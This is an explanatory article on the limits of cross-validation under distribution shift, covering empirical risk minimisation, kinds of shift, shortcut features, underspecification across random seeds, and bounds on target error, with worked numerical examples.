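# Can a model that passes cross-validation be trusted when the data change?

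## What does a good cross-validation score guarantee?

In supervised machine learning, a program builds a predictive model from examples with known answers, such as patient records that include the eventual diagnosis. Cross-validation is a common way to check such a model before anyone relies on it. The developer repeatedly hides part of the data, trains the model on the rest and measures the error on the hidden part. If the average error is low, the model usually goes into use.

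The cases a model is used on may differ from the examples it was trained on. For instance, a disease may become more common, a hospital may start to admit older patients, or doctors may change how they treat a condition. The training data come from the source distribution, and the cases the model is used on come from the target distribution. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. How far a good score can be trusted after a shift that nobody could describe in advance depends first on what the score measures.

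### Loss, risk and empirical risk

Write $x$ for the input (a patient's record), $y$ for the true answer and $f$ for the model. A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ puts a number on how bad a single prediction is. For yes-or-no questions the usual choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For numerical predictions it is often the squared error. The risk of a model is its expected loss over a stated distribution $P$ of cases:

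$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Under the 0–1 loss, risk is the long-run share of wrong answers. The subscript $P$ matters because a model's risk depends on the distribution of the data, so a claim about its risk under one distribution may not hold under another. Many papers omit the subscript because they consider only one distribution.

Nobody knows $P$ itself, so developers work with the average loss on a sample of $n$ cases, the empirical risk:

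$$\hat R_n(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the model in a class $\mathcal{F}$ that has the lowest empirical risk on the training sample, $\hat f = \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \hat R_n(f)$. Much of machine learning uses a variant of this method.

A model's error on its training data is a poor measure of how well it will predict new cases. Cornec (2010), in *Concentration inequalities of the cross-validation estimator for Empirical Risk Minimiser*, gives the example of the nearest-neighbour rule, which answers each query with the label of the most similar stored case. When the query comes from the training data, the most similar stored case is the query itself, so the training error can be zero even when the true risk is far from zero. This is why practitioners hold some cases back from training and use them to test the model.

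All of this assumes that the cases are independent draws from the same distribution $P$ (the i.i.d. assumption). Either part of this assumption can fail without the other. Ten scans of one patient are not independent, even if nothing at the hospital changes. After a distribution shift, new cases no longer come from $P$.

### The guarantee from a held-out test set

The cleanest guarantee comes from a single test set that played no part in building the model. Suppose the losses lie between 0 and 1, the model $f$ is fixed before anyone looks at the test cases, and the $n$ test cases are i.i.d. draws from $P$. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities can stray from its expectation, then gives

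$$\Pr\left(|\hat R_n(f) - R_P(f)| \ge t\right) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, gives the one-sided version as an upper limit on the risk, $R_P(f) \le \hat R_n(f) + \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Setting $\delta = 0.025$ on each side gives a two-sided 95% confidence interval. With 10,000 test cases, the margin is $\sqrt{\ln(40)/20{,}000} \approx 0.0136$, so if a model gets 5% of those cases wrong, the interval for its true error is about 3.6% to 6.4%.

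Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the losses, so its margin is conservative. The normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.4 points here. Both margins are proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving either one takes four times as many cases.

This result holds for any model, however opaque, and for any $P$, however complicated. The 95% means that at most one in twenty randomly drawn test sets would give an estimate that is off by more than the margin. But the interval applies only to this $f$ and this $P$.

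The requirement of a fixed model is easier to violate than it looks. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured the effects of common evaluation mistakes on a corpus of 2,047 tabular datasets, using the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Training the same model with ten random seeds and reporting the best run raised the AUC by 0.045 on average, although Roth attributes the differences between seeds to luck alone. With 10,000 rows, the inflation was only 0.005. This error therefore shrinks as the dataset grows, at least when the data are i.i.d.

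### How k-fold cross-validation works

Setting aside 10,000 cases is a luxury. With 1,000 cases in total, a developer would rather use each of them for both training and testing, and k-fold cross-validation does that. With $k = 5$ it runs as follows:

1. Shuffle the 1,000 cases and cut them into five folds of 200.
2. Train a model on four of the folds and compute its average loss on the fifth.
3. Do the same with each of the other folds as the hidden one, training from scratch every time.
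4. Average the five results. This is the cross-validation score.
5. Usually, train one more model on all 1,000 cases and put that one into use.

In symbols, let $A$ be the training procedure, $S_i$ the $i$-th fold, $m = n/k$ its size and $S_{-i}$ everything else. The score is

$$\widehat{CV} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{(x,y)\in S_i}\ell\big(A(S_{-i})(x),\,y\big)$$

The model in use, $A(S)$, does not appear in this formula. The score is an average over five other models, each trained on 800 cases. It is an unbiased estimate of the expected risk of the procedure $A$ when it trains on $n-m$ cases from $P$, so it applies to $A(S)$ only indirectly, as another model produced by the same procedure.

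Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) prove in *Cross-validation* that, for a linear model with Gaussian noise fitted by least squares, the cross-validation score is statistically independent of the fitted model's actual error, given the inputs. When an unlucky set of outcomes produces a worse model than usual, the score therefore does not tend to be worse. The proof covers only that special case, and the gap between the score and the model's actual error matters less as the sample grows. For ERM over a class of limited flexibility (finite VC dimension), Cornec shows that the difference between the score and the final model's risk goes to zero with more data. His proof also assumes i.i.d. cases.

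### The folds are not independent

A score needs a margin of error, and for cross-validation the margin is surprisingly hard to get. In the five-fold example any two training sets share 600 of their 800 cases, and every test fold sits inside the training data of the four other models. The errors are therefore correlated. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, worked out the consequence. Because the order of the cases does not matter, the variance of the score has only three ingredients:

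$$\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{CV}) = \frac{1}{n}\sigma^2 + \frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega + \frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single test error, $\omega$ is the covariance of two errors in the same fold, which come from the same model, and $\gamma$ is the covariance of two errors in different folds, whose models share training data.

Bengio and Grandvalet prove that no formula applied to the errors of one k-fold run estimates this variance without bias for every distribution. They show that any unbiased formula would have to be built from products of pairs of errors. The expected product of two errors is their covariance plus $\mu^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean error. To match the variance, the weights on the three kinds of product must be $1/n$, $(m-1)/n$ and $(n-m)/n$, which add up to 1. But the weights must add up to 0 for the $\mu^2$ terms to cancel, so no unbiased formula exists.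 Reshuffling the same data into new folds does not help, because it does not repeat the experiment independently.

In practice people often ignore the correlations, and the resulting intervals are too narrow. Bates and colleagues simulated a classifier with 90 cases and 1,000 features. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to meet the 10% target. Roth found that intervals were also too narrow on real datasets. Nominal 95% intervals computed from the spread of five fold scores contained the reference value only about 55% of the time, or 70% with a correction for having just five scores. These figures probably overstate the failure somewhat, because the reference value was itself a noisy estimate from held-out data.

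Valid intervals are still possible. The theorem rules out a formula that is unbiased for all distributions, but not good approximations under extra conditions. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) proves that the score is approximately normal in large samples and that a consistent estimate of its variance, where one exists, gives valid intervals. These results again assume, among other conditions, an i.i.d. sample from one population.

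### More folds, same source

More thorough cross-validation does not protect against change, and even within the source distribution the gains from extra folds are limited. O'Connell and Speiser find that the leading term of the variance does not depend on the number of folds, $k$. *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger, 2025) shows that for any empirical risk minimization procedure, the worst-case mean squared error of the score is at least of order $\sqrt{k}/n$, compared with $1/n$ for an independent test set of $n$ cases.

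When the data shift, the more basic problem is that cross-validation does not use the target distribution, $Q$. Every fold is a random part of one sample from $P$, so every held-out case also comes from $P$, and the expected score is an average of risks under $P$. If two hospitals with entirely different patients were considering the same model, the developer would give both the same score.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose a diagnostic model errs on 2% of patients under 65 and on 20% of older ones, and that one patient in ten in the source data is over 65. Its source risk is $0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 3.8\%$. In a hospital where half the patients are over 65, the risk of the very same model is 11%. A test set of 10,000 source cases pins down the 3.8% to within 1.4 points, and a million source cases pin it down to within 0.14. The extra data buy precision about a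 number that does not apply to the new hospital. (More training data may of course improve the model itself, including on older patients. The score remains an estimate of the source risk all the same.)

Random folds can even hide a shift that is already in the data. If records span several years, shuffling lets a model train on cases later than those it is tested on, an advantage it would not have in real use. Roth estimates that this raises AUC by an average of 0.023 across 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, and by almost nothing on benchmarks without real drift. Training on earlier records and testing on later ones removes this advantage, but it can only test for changes that have already happened.

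### Kinds of shift

A joint distribution over inputs $x$ and answers $y$ can be factored in two ways, $P(x,y) = P(x)P(y|x) = P(y)P(x|y)$. In each standard kind of shift, one factor changes while the other factor in the same product stays the same.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs $P(x)$ changes while the relation $P(y|x)$ between input and answer stays the same. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) gives the example of patient demographics that differ between hospitals. The invented hospital with older patients is also an example if age and the rest of the record mean the same thing in both places.

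In label shift, the frequency of the answers, $P(y)$, changes, but the way each answer shows up in the inputs, $P(x|y)$, stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes hospitals with different rates of a disease whose symptoms are identical everywhere. This difference matters because it changes what a positive test result means. If a test detects 90% of the sick and clears 90% of the healthy, a patient who tests positive has an 8% chance of being ill when 1% of patients have the disease, and a 50% chance when 10% have it.

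Concept shift is a change in $P(y|x)$ while the inputs look the same as before, for instance when a revised treatment protocol changes what happens to patients with a given record. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* calls this "label shift." In practice, $P(x)$ and $P(y|x)$ can also change together, and *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* points out that a remedy designed for either change alone does not fix the result.

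How far the inputs shift also matters. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability. If a hospital trains its model on adults and then uses it on children, the new inputs lie outside the source support. The model's errors on children add nothing to its source risk, so no source test set, however large, can reveal them.

### Two kinds of uncertainty and three states of knowledge

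Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Aleatoric uncertainty is this randomness in the outcome, which remains even when the distribution is fully known. Bates and colleagues set it high enough in their simulation that even the best possible classifier would have been wrong 20% of the time. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. More source data reduce epistemic uncertainty about the source, such as the margin of 1.4 points above, but not epistemic uncertainty about which distribution the model will be applied to next.

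Information about the target can reduce it, and developers may be in one of three positions. In the first, they have labelled target data and can measure the error again. By Hoeffding's inequality, 500 labelled cases from the new hospital are enough to estimate the model's error rate there to within about 6 percentage points with 95% confidence, with no assumption about how the two hospitals differ.

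With unlabelled target data, the developers can see who the new patients are but not what became of them. If the shift is purely a covariate shift, and the target inputs stay within the source support, they can reweight the source cases to match the new mix:

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of the inputs in the source and in the target. In the invented example older patients get a weight of 5 and younger ones a weight of 5/9, and the formula returns the correct 11%. Domain adaptation goes a step further and uses the unlabelled target cases in training. But whether $P(y|x)$ has stayed the same is not something the inputs can settle. After a pure concept shift the new records look just like the old ones, and the reweighted estimate would be wrong without any visible sign.

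Without any target data or a reliable description of what will change, we cannot measure the shift or reweight the existing data to match the target. This is called an unknown shift, and any bound on the error has to come from assumptions about how much or in what way the data can change. A hospital faces this problem if it buys a diagnostic model today for use in an epidemic that has not started.

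## Why can a model with low expected loss still fail badly?

The developer of a diagnostic model can measure its source risk to within a fraction of a point and still have little idea how it will perform in a future epidemic. Engineers who build bridges and boilers face a similar problem, since they cannot attach a probability to every load or fault. Kush Varshney, an electrical engineer at IBM, drew on their understanding of safety in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) to argue that a safe model needs more than low expected loss. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) extended the argument to machines such as surgical robots and self-driving cars.

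### Safety requires more than low risk

Both papers follow the philosopher Niklas Möller in defining safety as the reduction of both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful outcomes. An outcome is harmful only if its effect on people is severe enough to pass some threshold, so a missed cancer is a harm, unlike a poor film recommendation. Risk is the expected severity of an outcome whose probability distribution we know. Under epistemic uncertainty, we know only part of that distribution or none of it.

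If a hospital knows that 4% of a model's diagnoses will be wrong, it can plan for the errors, for instance by paying for second opinions. It cannot plan the same way if the share might be 4% or 40% and nobody can say how likely each figure is.

Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, went through 24 principles of safety engineering and concluded that the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes important aspects of them easier to understand. Varshney, in *When it comes to machine learning, are safety and ethics the same thing?*, gives the example of a boiler whose walls are thicker than they need to be. The extra steel does nothing at the pressures the designer expects, but it protects people at pressures that nobody foresaw. (Some decision theorists hold that a person can give a probability to anything, which would turn all uncertainty into risk. Varshney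 and Alemzadeh keep the two apart.)

ERM addresses the risk half of this definition. As the sample grows, the empirical risk of every model in a suitably limited class approaches its true risk $R_P(f)$, so ERM selects a model whose risk under $P$ is close to the lowest in the class. It does not address the uncertainty over whether the model will be used on data from $P$.

Varshney also criticizes the loss function, which usually compares only the prediction with the true answer. The 0–1 loss penalizes a spam filter equally for hiding a boss's urgent message and for hiding a newsletter. A developer can fix this within ERM by letting the loss also depend on the input, $\ell(x, f(x), y)$, if someone can specify how harmful each kind of error is. Changing the loss function can't fix uncertainty about the distribution, because it doesn't change where the training cases came from.

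### Three gaps in expected loss

Varshney and Alemzadeh describe three ways a model with low expected loss can still do harm. The most basic is that the training cases may come from the wrong distribution, and when the shift is unknown, nobody can identify the right one beforehand.

Training cases can also misrepresent the target less dramatically. Varshney worked on a model to predict which IBM employees would resign within the next six months. In the training set, past resignations were positive cases and current employees were negative ones. But some current employees were about to resign, so the labels were wrong for exactly the people the model had to find. Random folds of this dataset would all contain the same mistake.

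Even when the source distribution is the right one, a model can fail on kinds of cases that rarely appear in it. The IBM data might include only one employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion. Any prediction for such a person depends on the model's inductive bias, meaning the assumptions built into that type of model about how patterns continue where there are no data.

Suppose that the share of employees who resign is 5% just after a promotion and rises by two percentage points with each further year, and that nearly all the data cover the first eight years. A linear model would extend the line and predict 39% at 17 years. A decision tree, which splits the data into groups and predicts the average of each, would predict about 21% for the Australian employee, roughly the same as for someone at eight years. Both models fit the available data well, and the data contain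 almost no evidence about which is right at year 17.

Such errors have little effect on a cross-validation score. If one employee in a thousand belongs to the sparse region, a training set of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no one from it. Misclassifying everyone in the region would add only 0.1 percentage points to the source error rate. If a freeze on promotions later moved a fifth of the staff into this region, the same fault would add 20 points.

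Varshney and Alemzadeh's last point is that a model may make only a few predictions, and its error rate on those few can be much higher than its risk. Suppose a clinic uses a model with a true risk of 5% on ten patients. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 40%, and the chance of two or more is 8.6%. Two or more errors would mean an error rate of at least 20%, four times the risk. Over 10,000 patients, the error rate would almost never exceed 6%.

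The two papers treat this as another kind of uncertainty that expected loss ignores. It seems to fit their argument less well than the other gaps, because it is mostly aleatoric, and anyone who knows the risk can compute the chance of a bad run from the binomial distribution, as above. It still shows why an average is a poor summary for someone who will use a model ten times. The calculation becomes too optimistic if the ten patients share a cause of error, such as a new strain of a disease.

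### When is expected loss enough?

Varshney separates applications that inform consequential decisions about people, such as medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, from large-scale services where mistakes do little harm, such as a web portal that chooses which news story to show first. The portal can train on billions of data points, try out changes on live users and average the results over millions of clicks. Varshney argues that developers of these services can concentrate on minimising risk, as ERM does, because their errors do little harm and they face less uncertainty.

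The steady supply of new labels probably matters more here than the size of the training set. A portal records almost at once whether readers clicked on a story, so it always has labelled target data and can measure its error again after every change. Without the clicks, billions of old examples would be little help when readers' interests suddenly changed.

Varshney says there is no reason in advance why low stakes and low uncertainty should go together. Self-driving cars can collect enormous amounts of data, but a single error can kill. Varshney and Alemzadeh put them in a third group, with surgical robots, where there are too many possible situations for training data to cover even thinly.

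### A shortcut that lowers the source risk

ERM can also choose a bad model when data are plentiful and cover every input. It uses any feature that helps predict the label in the source data, including shortcuts, which are features whose relationship to the label is different in the target data.

In the IBM project, a few of the features that predicted whether people would resign reflected clauses in the contracts of employees whose company IBM had bought. The clauses committed them to stay for a fixed period, so the pattern was real but could not last beyond that period. The team noticed because it had insisted on a model made of readable rules. A good score on held-out employees would not have revealed the problem, since they had the same contracts.

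A small invented example shows why ERM prefers such a feature. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, each half the time. A stable feature $s$ agrees with the label in 85% of cases, in the source and everywhere else. A shortcut $c$ agrees with it in 95% of source cases. Given the label, the two features err independently. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a positive label are

$$\ln\frac{P(y=+1\mid s,c)}{P(y=-1\mid s,c)} = s\,\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} + c\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 1.73\,s + 2.94\,c$$

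The rule with the lowest risk predicts $+1$ when this sum is positive and $-1$ when it is negative. Because 2.94 is larger than 1.73, the sum always has the same sign as the shortcut $c$, so the stable feature affects the model's confidence but never its answer. The features disagree in 18.5% of source cases, and the shortcut is right in 77% of those, so a model that minimises risk should follow it every time.

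This model has an expected error of 5% in every fold of a cross-validation, against 15% for a model that uses only the stable feature. Any developer who compares the two scores will choose the shortcut. What happens next depends on how often the shortcut agrees with the label in the target:

| Agreement of the shortcut with the label | Error when following the shortcut | Error when following the stable feature |
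|---|---|---|
| 95% (as in the source) | 5% | 15% |
| 85% | 15% | 15% |
| 50% (uninformative) | 50% | 15% |
| 5% (reversed) | 95% | 15% |

The shortcut remains the better choice under a mild shift, until its agreement drops below 85%. After a reversal, relying on it fails badly, and the model's confidence does not reveal the failure. When both features point to the same answer, the model gives that answer a probability of 99%, but after a reversal it is right in only 23% of those cases.

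More source data would only make ERM more certain to find the rule that follows the shortcut. The result also depends little on the assumption that the errors are independent. However the errors are related, the share of source cases in which only the shortcut is right is 10 percentage points larger than the share in which only the stable feature is right. So as long as the two labels behave alike, the best source rule follows the shortcut. ERM correctly minimizes source risk here, but low source risk and good performance after the shift require different models.

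### Underspecification

If the stable feature also agreed with the label 95% of the time, as the shortcut does, each would be right half the time when they disagree. A model that followed either feature, or any mixture of the two, would then have a source error of 5%, even if it chose between them by coin toss whenever they disagreed. If the shortcut's relationship to the label reversed, the model that followed the stable feature would still be wrong in 5% of cases, while the one that followed the shortcut would be wrong in 95%. We could not have told these models apart with any amount of source data.

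D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this situation underspecification. By their definition, a pipeline (the full procedure for training and validating a model) is underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the source. Which model it returns may depend on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set the model's starting values or the order of the training cases.

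D'Amour and colleagues treat underspecification as a separate cause of failure from a structural mismatch between training and use, such as the original two-feature example. The cause affects whether a developer must give up source accuracy to protect against a reversal. When the features agree with the label 95% and 85% of the time, that protection means accepting 15% error in the source instead of 5%. When both agree with the label 95% of the time, a model that is safe against the reversal can be just as accurate in the source, but the developer needs some reason other than the source score to choose it.

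### An epidemic with two possible futures

The cleanest illustration in the 2020 preprint of the paper is a standard model of an epidemic. It divides a population of $N$ people into those who are susceptible ($S$), infectious ($I$) and recovered ($R$), and tracks how many move between the groups each day:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\frac{SI}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\frac{SI}{N} - \frac{I}{D}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{I}{D}$$

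The transmission rate $\beta$ determines how fast infectious people infect others, and $D$ is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. At the start of an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and the second equation simplifies to

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I$$

Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. A developer can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. Suppose the growth rate is 0.05 a day, so infections double about every 14 days. An infectious period of 7 days fits this growth with a transmission rate of about 0.193, since $0.193 - 1/7 \approx 0.05$, but a period of 28 days fits it just as well with a transmission rate of about 0.086. If the developer holds out some of the early days and tests both versions on them, both will pass.

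The forecasts for the rest of the epidemic are very different. The number of people whom one infectious person infects in a fully susceptible population is $R_0 = \beta D$, which is 1.35 for the shorter infectious period and 2.4 for the longer one. The equations imply that the largest share of the population infectious at one time is

$$\frac{I_{\max}}{N} = 1 - \frac{1 + \ln R_0}{R_0}$$

The share of people who are infectious on the worst day is about 4% in one case and 22% in the other. In a city of a million people, that is roughly 37,000 people compared with 219,000.

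The two versions also predict different effects from the same policy. If the city halves contact between people, $\beta$ halves. With a 7-day infectious period, infections then shrink by about 4.6% a day, but with a 28-day period they keep growing and double about every 97 days.

D'Amour and colleagues repeatedly fitted an epidemic model to the early part of a simulated epidemic, starting from different random values. The starting values determined which combination of transmission rate and infectious period the fit produced, and therefore how the model predicted the epidemic would continue. Later case counts would distinguish the fitted versions, because their predictions diverge once a noticeable share of the population has been infected. But a city deciding how many hospital beds to prepare needs the forecast before then.

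### Fifty image models and a thousand genetic scores

D'Amour and colleagues investigated whether the same thing happens in systems larger than the two-parameter epidemic model. They trained many models, changing only details that should not matter, usually the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. They checked that the models did equally well on ordinary held-out data, then stress-tested them on data that differed from the source in a chosen way.

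In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their accuracy on the standard ImageNet test was 75.9% ± 0.11 percentage points. That variation is smaller than the standard error from testing a single model on the test's 50,000 images, which is about 0.19 points. Nobody had a good reason to prefer one of the 50 models to another.

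D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, then used ImageNet-C, a version of the test set with artificial damage such as pixelation, motion blur and changes in contrast or brightness. They report that on some of these tests, accuracy varied between seeds by orders of magnitude more than on the undamaged images. Doing well on one kind of damage did not reliably predict doing well on another. They found a similar pattern in a larger model first trained on 300 million images, although they varied its seed only in the final stage of training.

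These results explain why the 50 models differ from one another, but not why all 50 do worse on damaged photographs, as image models generally do. Fifty seeds of one network are also a small sample of the models that fit ImageNet equally well. Other networks or training settings with the same accuracy could differ by more.

The genetic experiment used polygenic risk scores instead of a deep network. A polygenic risk score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, here the pressure inside the eye. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so within one population several variants in a cluster carry nearly the same information, and an analyst can choose any one to represent it. In another population, the same variants may be correlated differently. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores that differed in which variants represented the clusters, fitted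 them to British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, and tested them on British and non-British participants.

The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was 0.135. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the 1,000 scores ranked in the same order in both groups, and 0 would mean that the orders were unrelated. If the results are roughly bell-shaped, 0.135 means that the better of two scores in the British group is also better in the other group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores performed similarly in the British group, so the low correlation does not show that a score with a much larger error there would do just as well elsewhere.

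D'Amour and Heller describe further cases in medicine, where the stress tests resemble real changes in hospitals. When models that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina were tested on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, their performance varied more between seeds than their ordinary scores would have suggested. Models that recognise skin conditions had stable overall accuracy from seed to seed, but their accuracy for patients with a particular skin type varied. In models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, the training choices affected how much the predictions relied on the patient's physiology and how much on the way the hospital operates. A change in hospital routine could therefore harm one of these models but barely affect another with the same score.

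### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) reproduced the main finding with a modern speech recognition system. They used 460 hours of recorded audiobooks to adapt Granite-Speech-2B, a speech model built on a language model, and repeated the training with six random seeds. The resulting models' word error rates, roughly the number of mistakes per hundred words, differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from a different source. The model with the lowest error rate on the audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice.

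Some of this spread arises because Common Voice is harder, so Ginjala and colleagues divided the standard deviation across seeds by the average error on each test. The result was 1.1% on easy audiobooks, 4.7% on difficult ones and 18.6% on Common Voice, which suggests that difficulty explains part of the increase and the change of source explains most of it. Six runs are few, but a model about four times as large, run with three seeds, gave a similar result. Its spread was 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

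All the runs started from the same released weights, so the seed mainly affected the order of the training data and which parts of the network were randomly switched off at each step (dropout). When the researchers turned dropout off, at least 78% of the variation remained on the four measures they checked.

The differences were larger for some speakers than for others. In a dataset with information on ethnicity, Black speakers had the highest error rate, and the six models' error rates for this group spanned 4.68 points. A researcher with only one of the models would have reported a 95% interval 1.76 points wide, because the usual calculation accounts for the choice of test recordings but not for the choice of seed.

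In the same study, Ginjala and colleagues compared the effect of the seed with that of a deliberate design choice, how strongly the system compresses the audio. With 460 hours of training data, the seed mattered more on 23 of 30 measures of inequality between groups of speakers. With 960 hours of more varied recordings, it mattered more on only 6. Quantity alone does not seem to explain this drop, because going from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech had increased the variation between seeds by a factor of 1.37. Variety may explain it, but the experiment meant to separate the effects of variety and quantity was too small to settle the question.

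The size of the effect is less clear in medical imaging. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected results from studies that had trained the same model repeatedly. The standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.002 to 0.024 on scores from 0 to 1. They then simulated comparisons between two methods, each with a standard deviation of 0.01 between seeds. If one method scores 0.01 higher, this variation alone leaves about a 24% chance that it is really the worse one, however large the test set. But the studies they collected had test sets of only 16 to 188 cases. Sanchez and colleagues are uncertain about the effect on larger test sets but expect it to be smaller overall, though perhaps not within subgroups of patients.

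Changing the random seed does not always make a visible difference. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares three ways to select training text for language models and repeats each training run with three seeds, for 36 runs in all. The average score over seven tasks had a standard deviation of at most 0.66 percentage points between seeds, and the same selection method came first with every seed. This consistency is reassuring for comparing the methods, but it is weak evidence about shift because the study did not test changed data. The skin-condition models were also stable overall, and an average over seven tasks can stay the same while individual results change in opposite directions.

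### Stress tests and outside knowledge

If many models have the same source score, a developer can use other information to choose between them. D'Amour and Heller recommend that developers write down what a model must do beyond predicting well on held-out data, turn these requirements into stress tests, and consult experts in the field when the data are not enough. They expect developers to repeat the process because the requirements and the world keep changing.

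In the epidemic example, knowing the infectious period is enough to choose between the forecasts. If doctors have followed individual patients and found that people stay infectious for about 7 days, the growth rate of 0.05 implies a transmission rate of 0.193, which rules out the forecast of a 22% peak. The developer could not have learned the infectious period from the case counts, no matter how many they collected. For a new disease, though, the infectious period may itself be uncertain, and the developer should then report a range of forecasts.

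For the retina models, the equivalent would be to test each candidate on photographs from several cameras and keep the one that does well on all of them. If the candidates perform equally well on the source data, this choice sacrifices little accuracy there. But a stress test covers only a change that somebody thought of. Among the 50 ImageNet models, good performance on pixelated images did not reliably carry over to blurred ones. Similarly, a developer who selects a model for its performance on five cameras may have learned nothing about how it will perform on a different mix of patients.

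When there is a real conflict, as with the features that agree with the label 95% and 85% of the time, a stress test can expose the shortcut but can't show whether to give it up. A model that follows the shortcut has 5% error if nothing changes and 95% if the shortcut's relationship to the label reverses, while a model that follows the stable feature has 15% error in both cases. If these are the only two possibilities, the stable feature has the lower expected error once the chance of a reversal is above 11%. If the shift is unknown, that chance can't be estimated from the source data.

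## Can its error be bounded when the future distribution is unknown?

A hospital that cannot estimate the chance of a harmful shift might settle for a proof that the model's error will stay below, say, 20% however the data change. Source data alone cannot support such a proof, no matter how much the hospital collects. The theorems mostly concern which further assumptions are enough and whether anyone can check them.

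### Two worlds with the same source data

Suppose children will make up 30% of the target patients at the hospital that trained its model on adults. In two possible worlds, the adults are the same, but whenever a child has the disease in one world, a child with the same record is healthy in the other.

The source contains no children, so both worlds produce the same source data with the same probabilities, and a training procedure returns the same model in both. If that model is wrong about a share $a$ of the children in one world, it is right about exactly those children in the other world and wrong about the rest, a share of $1-a$. At least one of these shares is one half or more. Writing $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ for the target distributions in the two worlds, we get

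$$\max\big(R_{Q_1}(f),\,R_{Q_2}(f)\big) \;\ge\; 0.3\times\tfrac12 = 0.15$$

So in one of the worlds the model is wrong about at least 15% of all target patients. If the training procedure uses random numbers, the same bound applies to the model's expected error. The argument does not depend on the cross-validation score, so a perfect score would not lower this bound. Data from a million more adults would not lower it either, and neither would unlabelled target data, since the children's records are the same in both worlds.

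The argument also holds without a concept shift. Within each world, the relationship between records and labels is the same in the source and the target, so this is a pure covariate shift. The only problem is that the source data don't show which label goes with a child's record.

A model that tossed a coin for every child would have an expected error of 15% from the children in either world, and no method can guarantee less. The limit is higher when there are more possible answers. With ten possible diagnoses, we can imagine ten worlds, with each child's diagnosis different in every one, so any answer is right in only one world. The 10-world average error on children is then 90%, so in at least one world the model misdiagnoses at least 27% of all target patients.

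This doesn't show that models usually fail on new groups of patients. Children resemble adults in many ways, and a doctor may have good reasons to rule out one of the two worlds. But those reasons have to come from outside the source data, as did the infectious period that separated the two epidemic forecasts.

### A bound from total variation distance

If someone can limit how much the distribution will change, a limit on the error follows. A standard measure of the change is total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event:

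$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_{B}\,|P(B)-Q(B)|$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the earlier example of two hospitals, 10% of patients were over 65 in one and 50% in the other. If nothing else differs, the distance between them is 0.4. (Some authors double this number, including Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*.)

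Let $p$ and $q$ be the densities of the source and target over inputs and answers together. For a loss between 0 and 1,

$$R_Q(f)-R_P(f) = \int \ell(f(x),y)\,\big(q(x,y)-p(x,y)\big)\,dx\,dy \;\le\; \int_{q>p}(q-p)\,dx\,dy = \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

The inequality holds because cases that become rarer can only lower the risk, and cases that become more common can raise it by at most the increase in their probability. The target risk is therefore at most the source risk plus the distance. If a model's source error is 5% and the distance is 0.3, its target error is at most 35%.

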